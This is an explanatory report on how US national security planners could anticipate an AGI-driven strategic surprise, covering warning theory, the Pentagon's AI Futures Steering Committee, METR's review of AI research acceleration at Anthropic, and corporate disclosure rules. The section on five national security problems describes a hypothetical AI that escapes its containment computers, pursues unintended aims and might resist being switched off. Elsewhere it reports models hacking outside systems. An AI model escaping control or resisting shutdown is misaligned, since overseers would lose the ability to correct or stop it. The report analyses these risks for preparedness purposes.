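# Strategic surprise and AGI preparedness in US national security planning

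## What strategic surprise is, and why AGI could cause it

A strategic surprise is an event that overturns the assumptions behind a state's security plans before the state can adapt. The standard example for Americans is Japan's air attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Later examples include the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at human level or better across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, could cause the next one. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and they disagree about how soon anyone will succeed.

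RAND, a research organisation that has long worked for the Pentagon, began a programme on the subject in December 2023. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, the programme's founders, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, treat AI that replaces or outdoes people as technically credible, though they concede that the timing and consequences are uncertain. They take this position because assuming the opposite would leave the country "intellectually bankrupt" if AGI arrived.

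The shock could come from an American company as easily as from a foreign state. In March 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if a leading lab announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human programmers. Officials could learn of such a model from a press release, and the model might already have shifted the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace without anyone having launched an attack.

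### When a surprise counts as strategic

In the older literature on surprise, a rival does something nobody expected, which overturns long-held assumptions and forces the victim to change how it protects itself. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), written for Stanford's Hoover Institution, extends the idea to technology, with or without an enemy behind it. It defines a technological surprise as strategic if it "significantly and unexpectedly" invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response. The surprise must also catch someone responsible for policy off guard, however well informed the experts were.

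The definition's requirement of a major response is awkward. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that it makes the label partly discretionary, since policymakers choose how to respond. Read literally, the definition implies that a government that ignored a rival's AGI would have suffered no strategic surprise. It makes more sense to ask whether the event called for a major response, whether or not the government made one.

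A technology can surprise leaders by emerging at all, by when it arrives, by how people use it, by how fast it spreads or by its long-run effects. For a planner, these reduce to three questions: is it happening, when will it arrive, and what will it mean? Cold fusion, had it worked, would have surprised physicists by being possible at all. The Soviet atomic bomb surprised Washington by its timing. The test of August 1949 came years before American intelligence had expected it, and it helped push the United States towards thermonuclear weapons. Cheap quadcopter drones were already in the shops, and the surprise was that soldiers in Ukraine used them to spot for artillery and drop grenades.

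Spies and satellites can help establish whether a rival has a programme. They help less with predicting when a technology will arrive, and hardly at all with judging what it will mean, which depends on how armies, firms and criminals use it. Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the worst failures will be in judging what a technology means. With AGI, all three questions are open, even for the people building it.

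A country can be surprised by a technology that its experts already know is possible, as the United States was when the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit in 1957. Americans had assumed the Soviet Union was technologically backward, and were shocked that it launched a satellite first. The US government's responses included creating the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the forerunner of today's DARPA, in 1958.

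Langan Riekhof and Lin see the same pattern in the 2025 launch of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American policymakers had assumed that China could not produce competitive AI at scale because export controls cut it off from the most advanced chips. Most AI researchers were much less surprised, because there was public evidence of China's progress in its papers, patents and commercial activity. Officials seldom talked to those researchers. They also failed to imagine that Chinese engineers might tailor their software closely to weaker chips, a technique that had been known for decades but had gone out of fashion as chips got cheaper.

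### Why warning fails

In intelligence work, warning is a judgment that a threatening development is under way, delivered in time to act. Two classic accounts attribute its failures to different causes.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at RAND, wrote the first of them about Pearl Harbor. Wohlstetter (1962), *Pearl Harbor*, examines why the United States was unready even though it was reading secret Japanese codes and could usually predict Tokyo's diplomatic moves. Her answer, as summarized in RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), is that analysts missed the signals amid the noise. A signal is evidence that points to the coming event, and noise is the mass of material that points somewhere else or nowhere. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, some intelligence named Pearl Harbor as a possible target, but other reports pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines.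 Earlier false alarms had also made the country less vigilant, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

The reports that mattered were obvious after the attack, but beforehand they looked like the rest, and collecting more reports would have added noise along with signals. There is also plenty of noise about AI. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that a real scientific breakthrough is hard to tell from an error when it first appears, and that many results the media and research institutions advertise as revolutionary turn out to be hype.

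An analyst who spots a warning sign must then decide whether to report it. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this decision as a choice between alerting the leader now and waiting for more information. The analyst starts with prior probabilities for the possible scenarios, revises them with each new signal, and considers how fast the crisis is moving and what the leader is likely to want. In a simplified version, an alert is justified when the probability of an attack multiplied by the loss the alert would prevent is greater than the loss the alert itself would cause. A one-in-ten chance of attack therefore justifies an alert if the loss prevented is more than ten times the loss caused. But an analyst who follows this rule at one-in-ten odds will be wrong nine times out of ten, and each false alarm makes the leader more likely to ignore the next alert.

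The political scientist Richard Betts attributed strategic surprise mainly to leaders. His 1980 article, *Surprise Despite Warning*, argues that governments that suffer sudden attacks have often had warning and failed to act on it in time. Langan Riekhof and Lin, who draw on Betts, list some of the reasons. The warning came too early, the event seemed improbable, or leaders were dealing with something more urgent. Sometimes leaders ignored the experts because the danger did not suit their agenda. Before COVID-19, governments had received numerous warnings of a global pandemic.

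Wohlstetter's account suggests that the remedy is better analysis, but if Betts is right, better analysis alone would help little, and the effort should go into deciding beforehand what leaders will do when a warning comes. Most of the historical cases involve some of both failures. Langan Riekhof and Lin also ask for better foresight, but they want reviews of past surprises to examine why nobody had made contingency plans. They argue that policymakers can escape blame for their own inaction when the discussion is about failed warnings. The DeepSeek episode gives their view some support, since the evidence was public but the right people weren't talking to each other.

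Governments can also see threats that are not there. In 2002 the US intelligence community judged that Iraq was continuing its programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. This was a reasonable inference, since Saddam Hussein had used such weapons before, practised deception and obstructed inspectors, but American troops found no such programme. An intelligence service determined never to miss a rival's AGI project is more likely to see one that does not exist, and in a tense race that mistake could lead to war.

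### What AGI means, and what "Super Intelligence" means

Warning about AGI is also difficult because there is no agreed test for whether it has been achieved. The analysts Wohlstetter studied did not have this problem, since everyone could agree on whether bombs had fallen on Hawaii.

In the Senate testimony, Mitre defined AGI as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. This definition is hard to apply because it leaves open how wide the variety must be and which humans set the level. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, uses a far stricter threshold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call this threshold "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, meaning AI that beats the top human experts at virtually all tasks.

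Suppose that a Chinese model can do most office work about as well as a competent employee, but is still worse than the best cryptographers and weapons designers at their work. An official using Mitre's wording could tell the president that China has AGI, while a colleague using the AI Futures threshold could say that it does not, and both would have read the evidence correctly. Mitre and Predd themselves describe the threshold as "potentially unknowable". If a plan takes effect "when a rival achieves AGI", officials would therefore have to argue about the definition first, losing time the plan was supposed to save. A plan that named particular abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help, would give them something they could check.

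Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a step beyond AGI. The US government, however, now uses almost the same word for AI in general. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans set, which would include a spam filter.

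The change is also incomplete. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old term, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. By December, Giella found agencies mixing the two terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but half of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

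In government documents, "Super Intelligence" means AI of any kind, while "superintelligence" means a hypothetical machine that outthinks everyone. The two can be confused in speech and in hurried summaries, where the capitals disappear. An official who hears that a rival has made progress in superintelligence might be hearing about an ordinary AI product, such as a customer-service chatbot.

### Five problems for national security

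In Washington's policy debate, the most widely used account of what AGI might do to a country's security is a list of five problems. Mitre and Predd published the list in February 2025, and Mitre presented it to the Senate the following month.

One possibility is that AGI might suddenly give one side a wonder weapon, meaning a decisive military capability. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", in which a system is so good at finding holes in enemy networks that it could disable all of an opponent's means of retaliating through cyberspace. Whoever had it first would hold a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power from reaching AGI first, at least until someone else could copy or block it.

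Systemic shifts are slower. AGI changes the ingredients of national power, and the state that adopts it best comes out ahead. Mitre draws on historical work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who found that adopting a military technology well tends to matter more than inventing it. Britain, for example, sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but Germany got more out of them in 1940 by combining them with radio for fast armoured attacks. AGI could tip the balance between hiders and finders. If a machine can sift sensor data well enough to track mobile missile launchers, an army that relies on hiding its launchers loses that protection, regardless of who built the machine.

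AGI could also empower nonexperts. Mitre describes a "malicious mentor" that explains to an amateur each step of making a dangerous weapon, such as virulent malware. He grants that building a weapon of mass destruction takes much more than knowing how. But he worries that the practical obstacles are falling too, partly because AI agents can now carry out some of the steps themselves.

Mitre and Predd use "artificial entities" to mean AGI systems that act as independent players in world affairs. The example in the testimony is a system skilled at programming that escapes the computers meant to contain it and operates across the internet, pursuing aims its designers did not intend. In the extreme, it might resist being switched off, since it could not then reach its goals. Classic theories of surprise do not account for such an event, because no government or terrorist group planned it.

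The fifth problem is instability, which could arise even if no one builds AGI. States may act on what they believe a rival is about to gain, so a false report of an imminent breakthrough could set off an arms build-up or an attack as readily as a true one. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), discusses this danger.

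The list sorts the problems, but Mitre did not assign them probabilities. Its main value is that it stops planners from preparing only for a wonder weapon. An intelligence service that watches only for a dramatic Chinese breakthrough could miss a slow change in which the United States invents the technology and China puts it to better use. Mitre warned in a later talk, summarised in NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), that progress on one problem could worsen another. Racing to be first, for instance, is a natural response to the fear of a rival's wonder weapon, but it adds to instability. Sharing powerful models widely would reduce any first-mover advantage but give more people access to a malicious mentor.

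### How AGI differs from the bomb and the satellite

Governments ran the programmes that produced the atomic bomb and Sputnik, but private companies are building AGI. Those companies therefore hold the best evidence about how close it is, and officials in Washington may know less about an American AGI project than they did about their own weapons laboratories in 1945.

Even when outsiders can inspect an AI developer, much of what they learn may stay secret. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. Its staff saw internal performance data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. But the public version of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence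 METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact this evidence and did so to avoid helping other AI developers. That motive is sensible for a company, but the redactions make it harder to warn of a strategic surprise.

A company also can't always tell whether its own models have crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the danger that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

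Much of AGI is also software. Training it takes large data centres, which are hard to hide, but the finished product is a set of files. A country that stole the plans for an atomic bomb still needed years to produce the uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, needs only enough chips to run it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and may get the weights as well. Clever software can also make up for missing hardware, as DeepSeek showed, so estimates of a rival's progress based on counting chips can be wrong.

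AI progress may speed itself up, and for warning this is its most important difference from a bomb. AI models already do part of the work of making better models, whereas a bomb does not help its makers design the next one. If the models' share of the work grows, the time between the first worrying sign and the event shrinks. A rival that would need two more years at last year's pace needs only one if the pace has doubled, and less if it is still rising.

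METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other labs. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. But METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

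On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project updated its forecast. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human team with no AI. All the forecasters in the update judged that this would probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. AGI by Mitre's looser definition would presumably come sooner than TED-AI.

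The METR report influenced them most. From it they derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, about 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4 percent. They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up, has a median of February 2027.

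The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because several rely on data from the same company. The group's record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They wrote the November update in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

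Other forecasters changed their estimates as well. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes that many sceptics remain. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures forecasters, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029; by November the whole group thought 2027 likely. The size of that swing may be more useful to a planner than any of the dates, because the Pentagon writes a National Defense Strategy only about once every four years.

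## Who in Washington is responsible, and what AI companies tell them

In December 2025, Congress gave a committee of senior Pentagon officials the job of preparing for AGI. The committee has authority only within the Pentagon, and Congress gave it no power to make AI companies answer questions. Officials depend largely on what the companies choose to tell them about the best American models.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

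U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy, required the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-ranking military officer. The other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

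Congress gave the committee six duties. It must write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than today's, including systems that approach or reach AGI. It must analyse where the technology is heading, from frontier models (the most capable at a given time) to new chip designs. It must assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI. It must assess how advanced AI inside the Pentagon's own networks would affect commanders. It must write a strategy for adopting such AI, with measurable goals and ways for humans to override it. It must study the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop options for defending against it.

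The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report, including a public section, by 31 January 2027. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI to replace the best human AI researchers during that year.

Congress did not define AGI for the committee, although it defined "innovation ecosystem" in the same section. An earlier Senate bill would have named the body the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. Jon Harper's DefenseScoop article on the provision, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, uses IBM's definition, under which AGI can match or exceed human abilities "across any task". That is much stricter than Mitre's definition, which refers to a "wide variety" of tasks, so the committee's January report could depend on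 which wording it adopts.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, doubt that the committee has the means to do its job. Congress provided no dedicated staff or budget, and the committee might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its members already have full-time jobs running the armed forces, so they may hand the work to subordinates with less power, who could write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. The analysts also think the committee could succeed. The Pentagon has used similar committees to force action on software and autonomous systems, and a deadline from Congress helps a neglected subject compete for leaders' attention.

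It is unclear whether the committee has met. As of 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating it, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. They did not take this as proof of failure, since Congress had not required the Pentagon to announce anything. Senator Jim Banks had already requested a staff-level briefing within 60 days in a letter of 3 March (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wrote that DeepSeek had surprised much of the national security community, and asked how well the Pentagon could predict the capabilities of Chinese models before their release.

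Nearly all of Banks's questions concern China. The committee's six duties have a similar slant. Two are about adversaries, and the closest any comes to covering a breakthrough at an American company is the general instruction to forecast where the technology is going.

### A Pentagon in a hurry

The committee belongs to a department under orders to adopt AI fast. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. The argument for haste is serious, since Horowitz's history of military technology suggests that a country gains more by being the best at adopting an invention than by inventing it. But the memo does not help an official who wants to delay a system because nobody understands it yet.

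Hegseth also created a "barrier removal SWAT team" in the Pentagon's research and engineering office. According to an article carried by Air University, the Air Force's college, the team can waive any requirement not set by statute and refers other obstacles to the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary therefore hears complaints that testing slows adoption and also co-chairs the steering committee, which must limit the risks of adopting AI too quickly.

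Much of the detailed work falls to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary, had the office report directly to her because she wanted it "empowered", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The Pentagon has since moved it into the directorate of Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, according to an article on a George Washington University website. This puts a layer of management between the AI chief and the deputy secretary, though the steering committee, if it meets, would bring the two together four times a year.

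An audit in October 2026 suggests that the Pentagon staffs this work thinly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI systems safe and trustworthy. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the CDAO had filled only three of the programme's 10 authorised posts as of February 2026. The programme's working council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter. CDAO officials attributed these problems to other priorities. The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

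The audit did not cover AGI, and the staffing figure is several months old. But a steering committee without staff must borrow people from offices like this one. The council's long gap between meetings is also a precedent for what LawAI's analysts fear, because its members had other work and no outside deadline.

### What Memorandum 11 orders, and what it leaves out

The president's main directive on the subject is *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. Its public text never mentions AGI. Trump also ordered a classified annex, due within 90 days, which may mention it.

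Several of the orders would still help prevent a surprise. The director of national intelligence must prioritise collecting and analysing information about foreign AI, from chips to government policies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, must help produce standard methods for testing AI in national security systems. The 120-day deadline for these methods fell on 3 October. Trump also ordered a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on, and a plan that includes a national security test range for AI, if Congress pays for it.

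The memorandum has no matching order to track what American companies are building. It directs agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, mainly to protect the companies' technology from theft, and to buy new models faster, so that national security staff no longer use older models than the public does. An agency could fully carry out the instruction to buy faster and still know nothing about unreleased models.

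Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, describes the government as a large customer for a technology it did not design and "cannot replicate". He and Horowitz assess the memorandum with different emphases in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen thinks it is a sensible way to manage this dependence, because it requires reliability through contracts and builds up the government's own testing. Horowitz finds more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, and doubts whether people will trust this administration to apply the safeguards.

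### A proposal for a dedicated AGI office

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the CDAO (Harrigan, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Its staff would run exercises, write crisis response plans and identify powers the Pentagon lacks. They would also study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a secure project. A separate cell of analysts would follow China's progress and report at least once a year.

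The proposal addresses two weaknesses of the steering committee. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts across many fields, including cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and self-improvement. It would also have the CDAO sort AGI into tiers by the abilities that matter most for security. At least half of the technical staff would need advanced training or equivalent experience in AI, and staff would spend at least 90 days at a time working at AI companies and laboratories.

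Those exchanges might be the most useful part, because officials who had recently worked inside a company would know what evidence to ask for. But Harrigan's amendment would add a long list of duties to an office that has had trouble filling its existing posts, and it would have no force unless Congress adopted it. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House and Senate drafts of the 2027 bill include provisions on reporting AI incidents within the Pentagon, using AI agents at scale and promoting competition among suppliers.

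### What companies have to disclose

A US company could cause a strategic surprise with a model that no one outside the company has seen. It might keep its strongest model for internal use because it judged the model unsafe to release, or because the model was more valuable for doing research than as a product. The company's public models would then be a poor guide to its capabilities.

The federal government has few ways to compel a company to report on such a model. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that restored a kind of review before release, but it is voluntary. California and New York have enacted reporting requirements for developers of frontier models, which Basumallik and colleagues cite as examples of rules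 that do not set performance thresholds.

Under the June order, companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before public release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the arrangement includes a classified threshold, and describes August meetings between the White House and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The 30 days are counted back from release, so the testing period never begins for a model that a company doesn't release. The tests may also be narrow. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes the framework as a way of assessing cyber capabilities. A tester who assesses only those might find that a model could break into a power company's network, but miss that it could run most of its developer's research.

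Contracts give the government more leverage, but mainly over products it buys. Memorandum 11 tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These rules grew out of a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz recount that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. If the government relies on contracts to learn about a leading developer's work, it may lose its best source of information when the two fall out.

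In Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act, Congress separately told the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses. The assessment framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems by January 2028. A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, and systems used only for research do not count. Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. For example, an experimental model that 40 specialists used to design cyber operations would not qualify.

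Companies also disclose risks to investors when they prepare to sell shares. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in a leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". This warning is too general for an intelligence analyst to act on, though it protects the company from angry shareholders.

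### The voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and leaves open the possibility of future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". Basu describes the policy as self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them.

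A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has to turn the accord into working arrangements. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other dual-use applications; and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026).

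According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force has also told AI companies to report incidents. Incident reports are useful, but they arrive after something has gone wrong. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Officials would have learned about the hacking from an incident report, but they would have needed the internal warnings to learn about the danger in advance.

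An AGI might not cause any incident. A company could train a model that does the work of its best researchers and use it quietly for six months without breaking any rule. The public accounts of the accord and the June framework include no requirement that the company tell Washington about such a model.

### What METR's access to Anthropic revealed

METR's assessment of Anthropic gives an idea of how much more outsiders can learn with access to a company's internal data. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR saw performance data and internal figures on training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, which it needed mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

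METR's main measurement used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4, for at least two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3. Planners should use that whole range, because a rival's two-year lead time shrinks to about 18 months at 1.3 and to eight months at 3.

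The inspectors also saw how a company's public statements could differ from its private ones. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two, and added that this was more likely to be too high than too low but that a factor above two was plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) presents these comparisons.

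Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but it would have misled an official trying to judge how close the company was to a doubling. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.2 or 1.97. An official who receives such a statement should ask for the number, the range around it and the data behind both.

Outside reviewers can also find weak reasoning that a company has missed or tolerated. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the company's models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Earlier METR research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys.

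These reviews take time, however. METR published its opinion of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. If progress has doubled in speed, Anthropic could have made as much progress in those weeks as it used to make in seven months.

Redaction limits what everyone else can learn, but METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed material and to state whether its findings depended on that material. METR therefore published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where the gaps are, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

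Seeing all the hidden evidence would not have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. The amount of code a company produces, for example, is hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how an increase in code translates into faster research, and stresses that some colleagues disagree with the model. In the simplest case, researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if AI made the coding instantaneous, they could finish only twice as many projects. If the company produced eight times as much code, either its research would not need much of that code or the proportions would have changed.

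People without access to the redacted evidence have to extrapolate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses METR's conclusions to argue that AI able to improve itself without human help could be less than a year away. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. The redacted evidence might help to decide between these possibilities. Avoiding helping competitors is a good reason to keep it from the public, but not from a few officials with security clearances. An agreement to give those officials the full version would do the company little harm if they kept it secret.

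### Testing a company's claim to have built AGI

If the head of an American company called the White House to say the company had built AGI, officials would have to break the claim into questions whose answers they could check, because there is no agreed test for AGI. They can rehearse this in exercises, but they need to settle the questions beforehand.

They should first ask which tasks the model can do. The company should state its definition of AGI and give results for each field separately, because an average can hide a serious weakness. A model that succeeds at 95 percent of tasks in nine fields and 10 percent in the tenth has an average of 86.5 percent. If the tenth field is running a long project without supervision, the model is a very good tool but a poor replacement for a workforce. Harrigan's list of fields is a reasonable starting point. Someone outside the company should choose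 new tasks, since the model may have been trained on published tests. The tasks should also include messy work with no clear right answer, where METR had the least evidence.

Cost determines how much the ability matters. Mitre's example was a model that could do the work of a million programmers. If each of those million cost $5 an hour, running them all around the clock would cost $120 million a day, which a large company or a government could afford for a short campaign. At $500 an hour, it would cost $12 billion a day, and nobody could use it at that scale. Officials should ask what a completed task costs with failed attempts included, how quickly that price is falling, and how many copies the company could run at once on the chips it has.

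Officials also need to know how much people helped, because a demonstration can conceal that someone chose a suitable problem, corrected the model halfway through or picked the best of many answers. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten has an 88 percent chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, and an expert who can pick out the right answer will make the model look reliable. The company should hand over complete logs of its tests, including the failures, with a note of every point at which a person stepped in.

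People outside the company then need to repeat the results without its staff present, using the same version of the model and the same computing budget. Government specialists would have to handle tasks that involve weapons or classified networks, while an independent group such as METR could test general research and office work. The tests also need enough tasks, because a model that passes 30 out of 30 could still have a true failure rate of almost 10 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That rate would be tolerable in a research assistant but alarming in a system that controls weapons.

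Before the tests begin, the company and the evaluators should write down which results would disprove the claim. They might agree that it fails if the model scores below the human experts in any of the named fields, if its performance drops sharply on new tasks, or if it cannot finish a month-long project without people stepping in when it gets stuck. Otherwise, the company can explain away each failure as a flaw in the test, and sceptics can raise the standard after each success.

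A full set of tests could take as long as METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic. Officials would need a provisional answer within days, so they should first test for the abilities that could do the most harm soonest, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. A model might have these abilities without meeting the agreed definition of AGI, and the government would still have an urgent problem.

Officials should apply the same questions when a company denies having AGI. A company that fears regulation or a public outcry has a reason to understate what it has built, and its employees may honestly disagree about whether it is AGI. Denials are harder to check than claims to have AGI, since a low score may only mean that the evaluators did not know how to get the model to perform at its best. Evaluators would need to try as hard as the company's own engineers to make the model succeed.

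## Estimating how far China has got

American officials can ask an American company to let them test its model, but they have to judge China's progress from what Chinese leaders and engineers say, what is known about chips and data centres, and how well the models that Chinese companies release perform. This evidence bears on whether China is trying to build AGI, whether it has the means, and what its models can do now. These questions need separate answers because Beijing could want AGI but lack the chips for it, or a Chinese company could build it while the Communist Party was thinking mainly about factories.

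### What China intends

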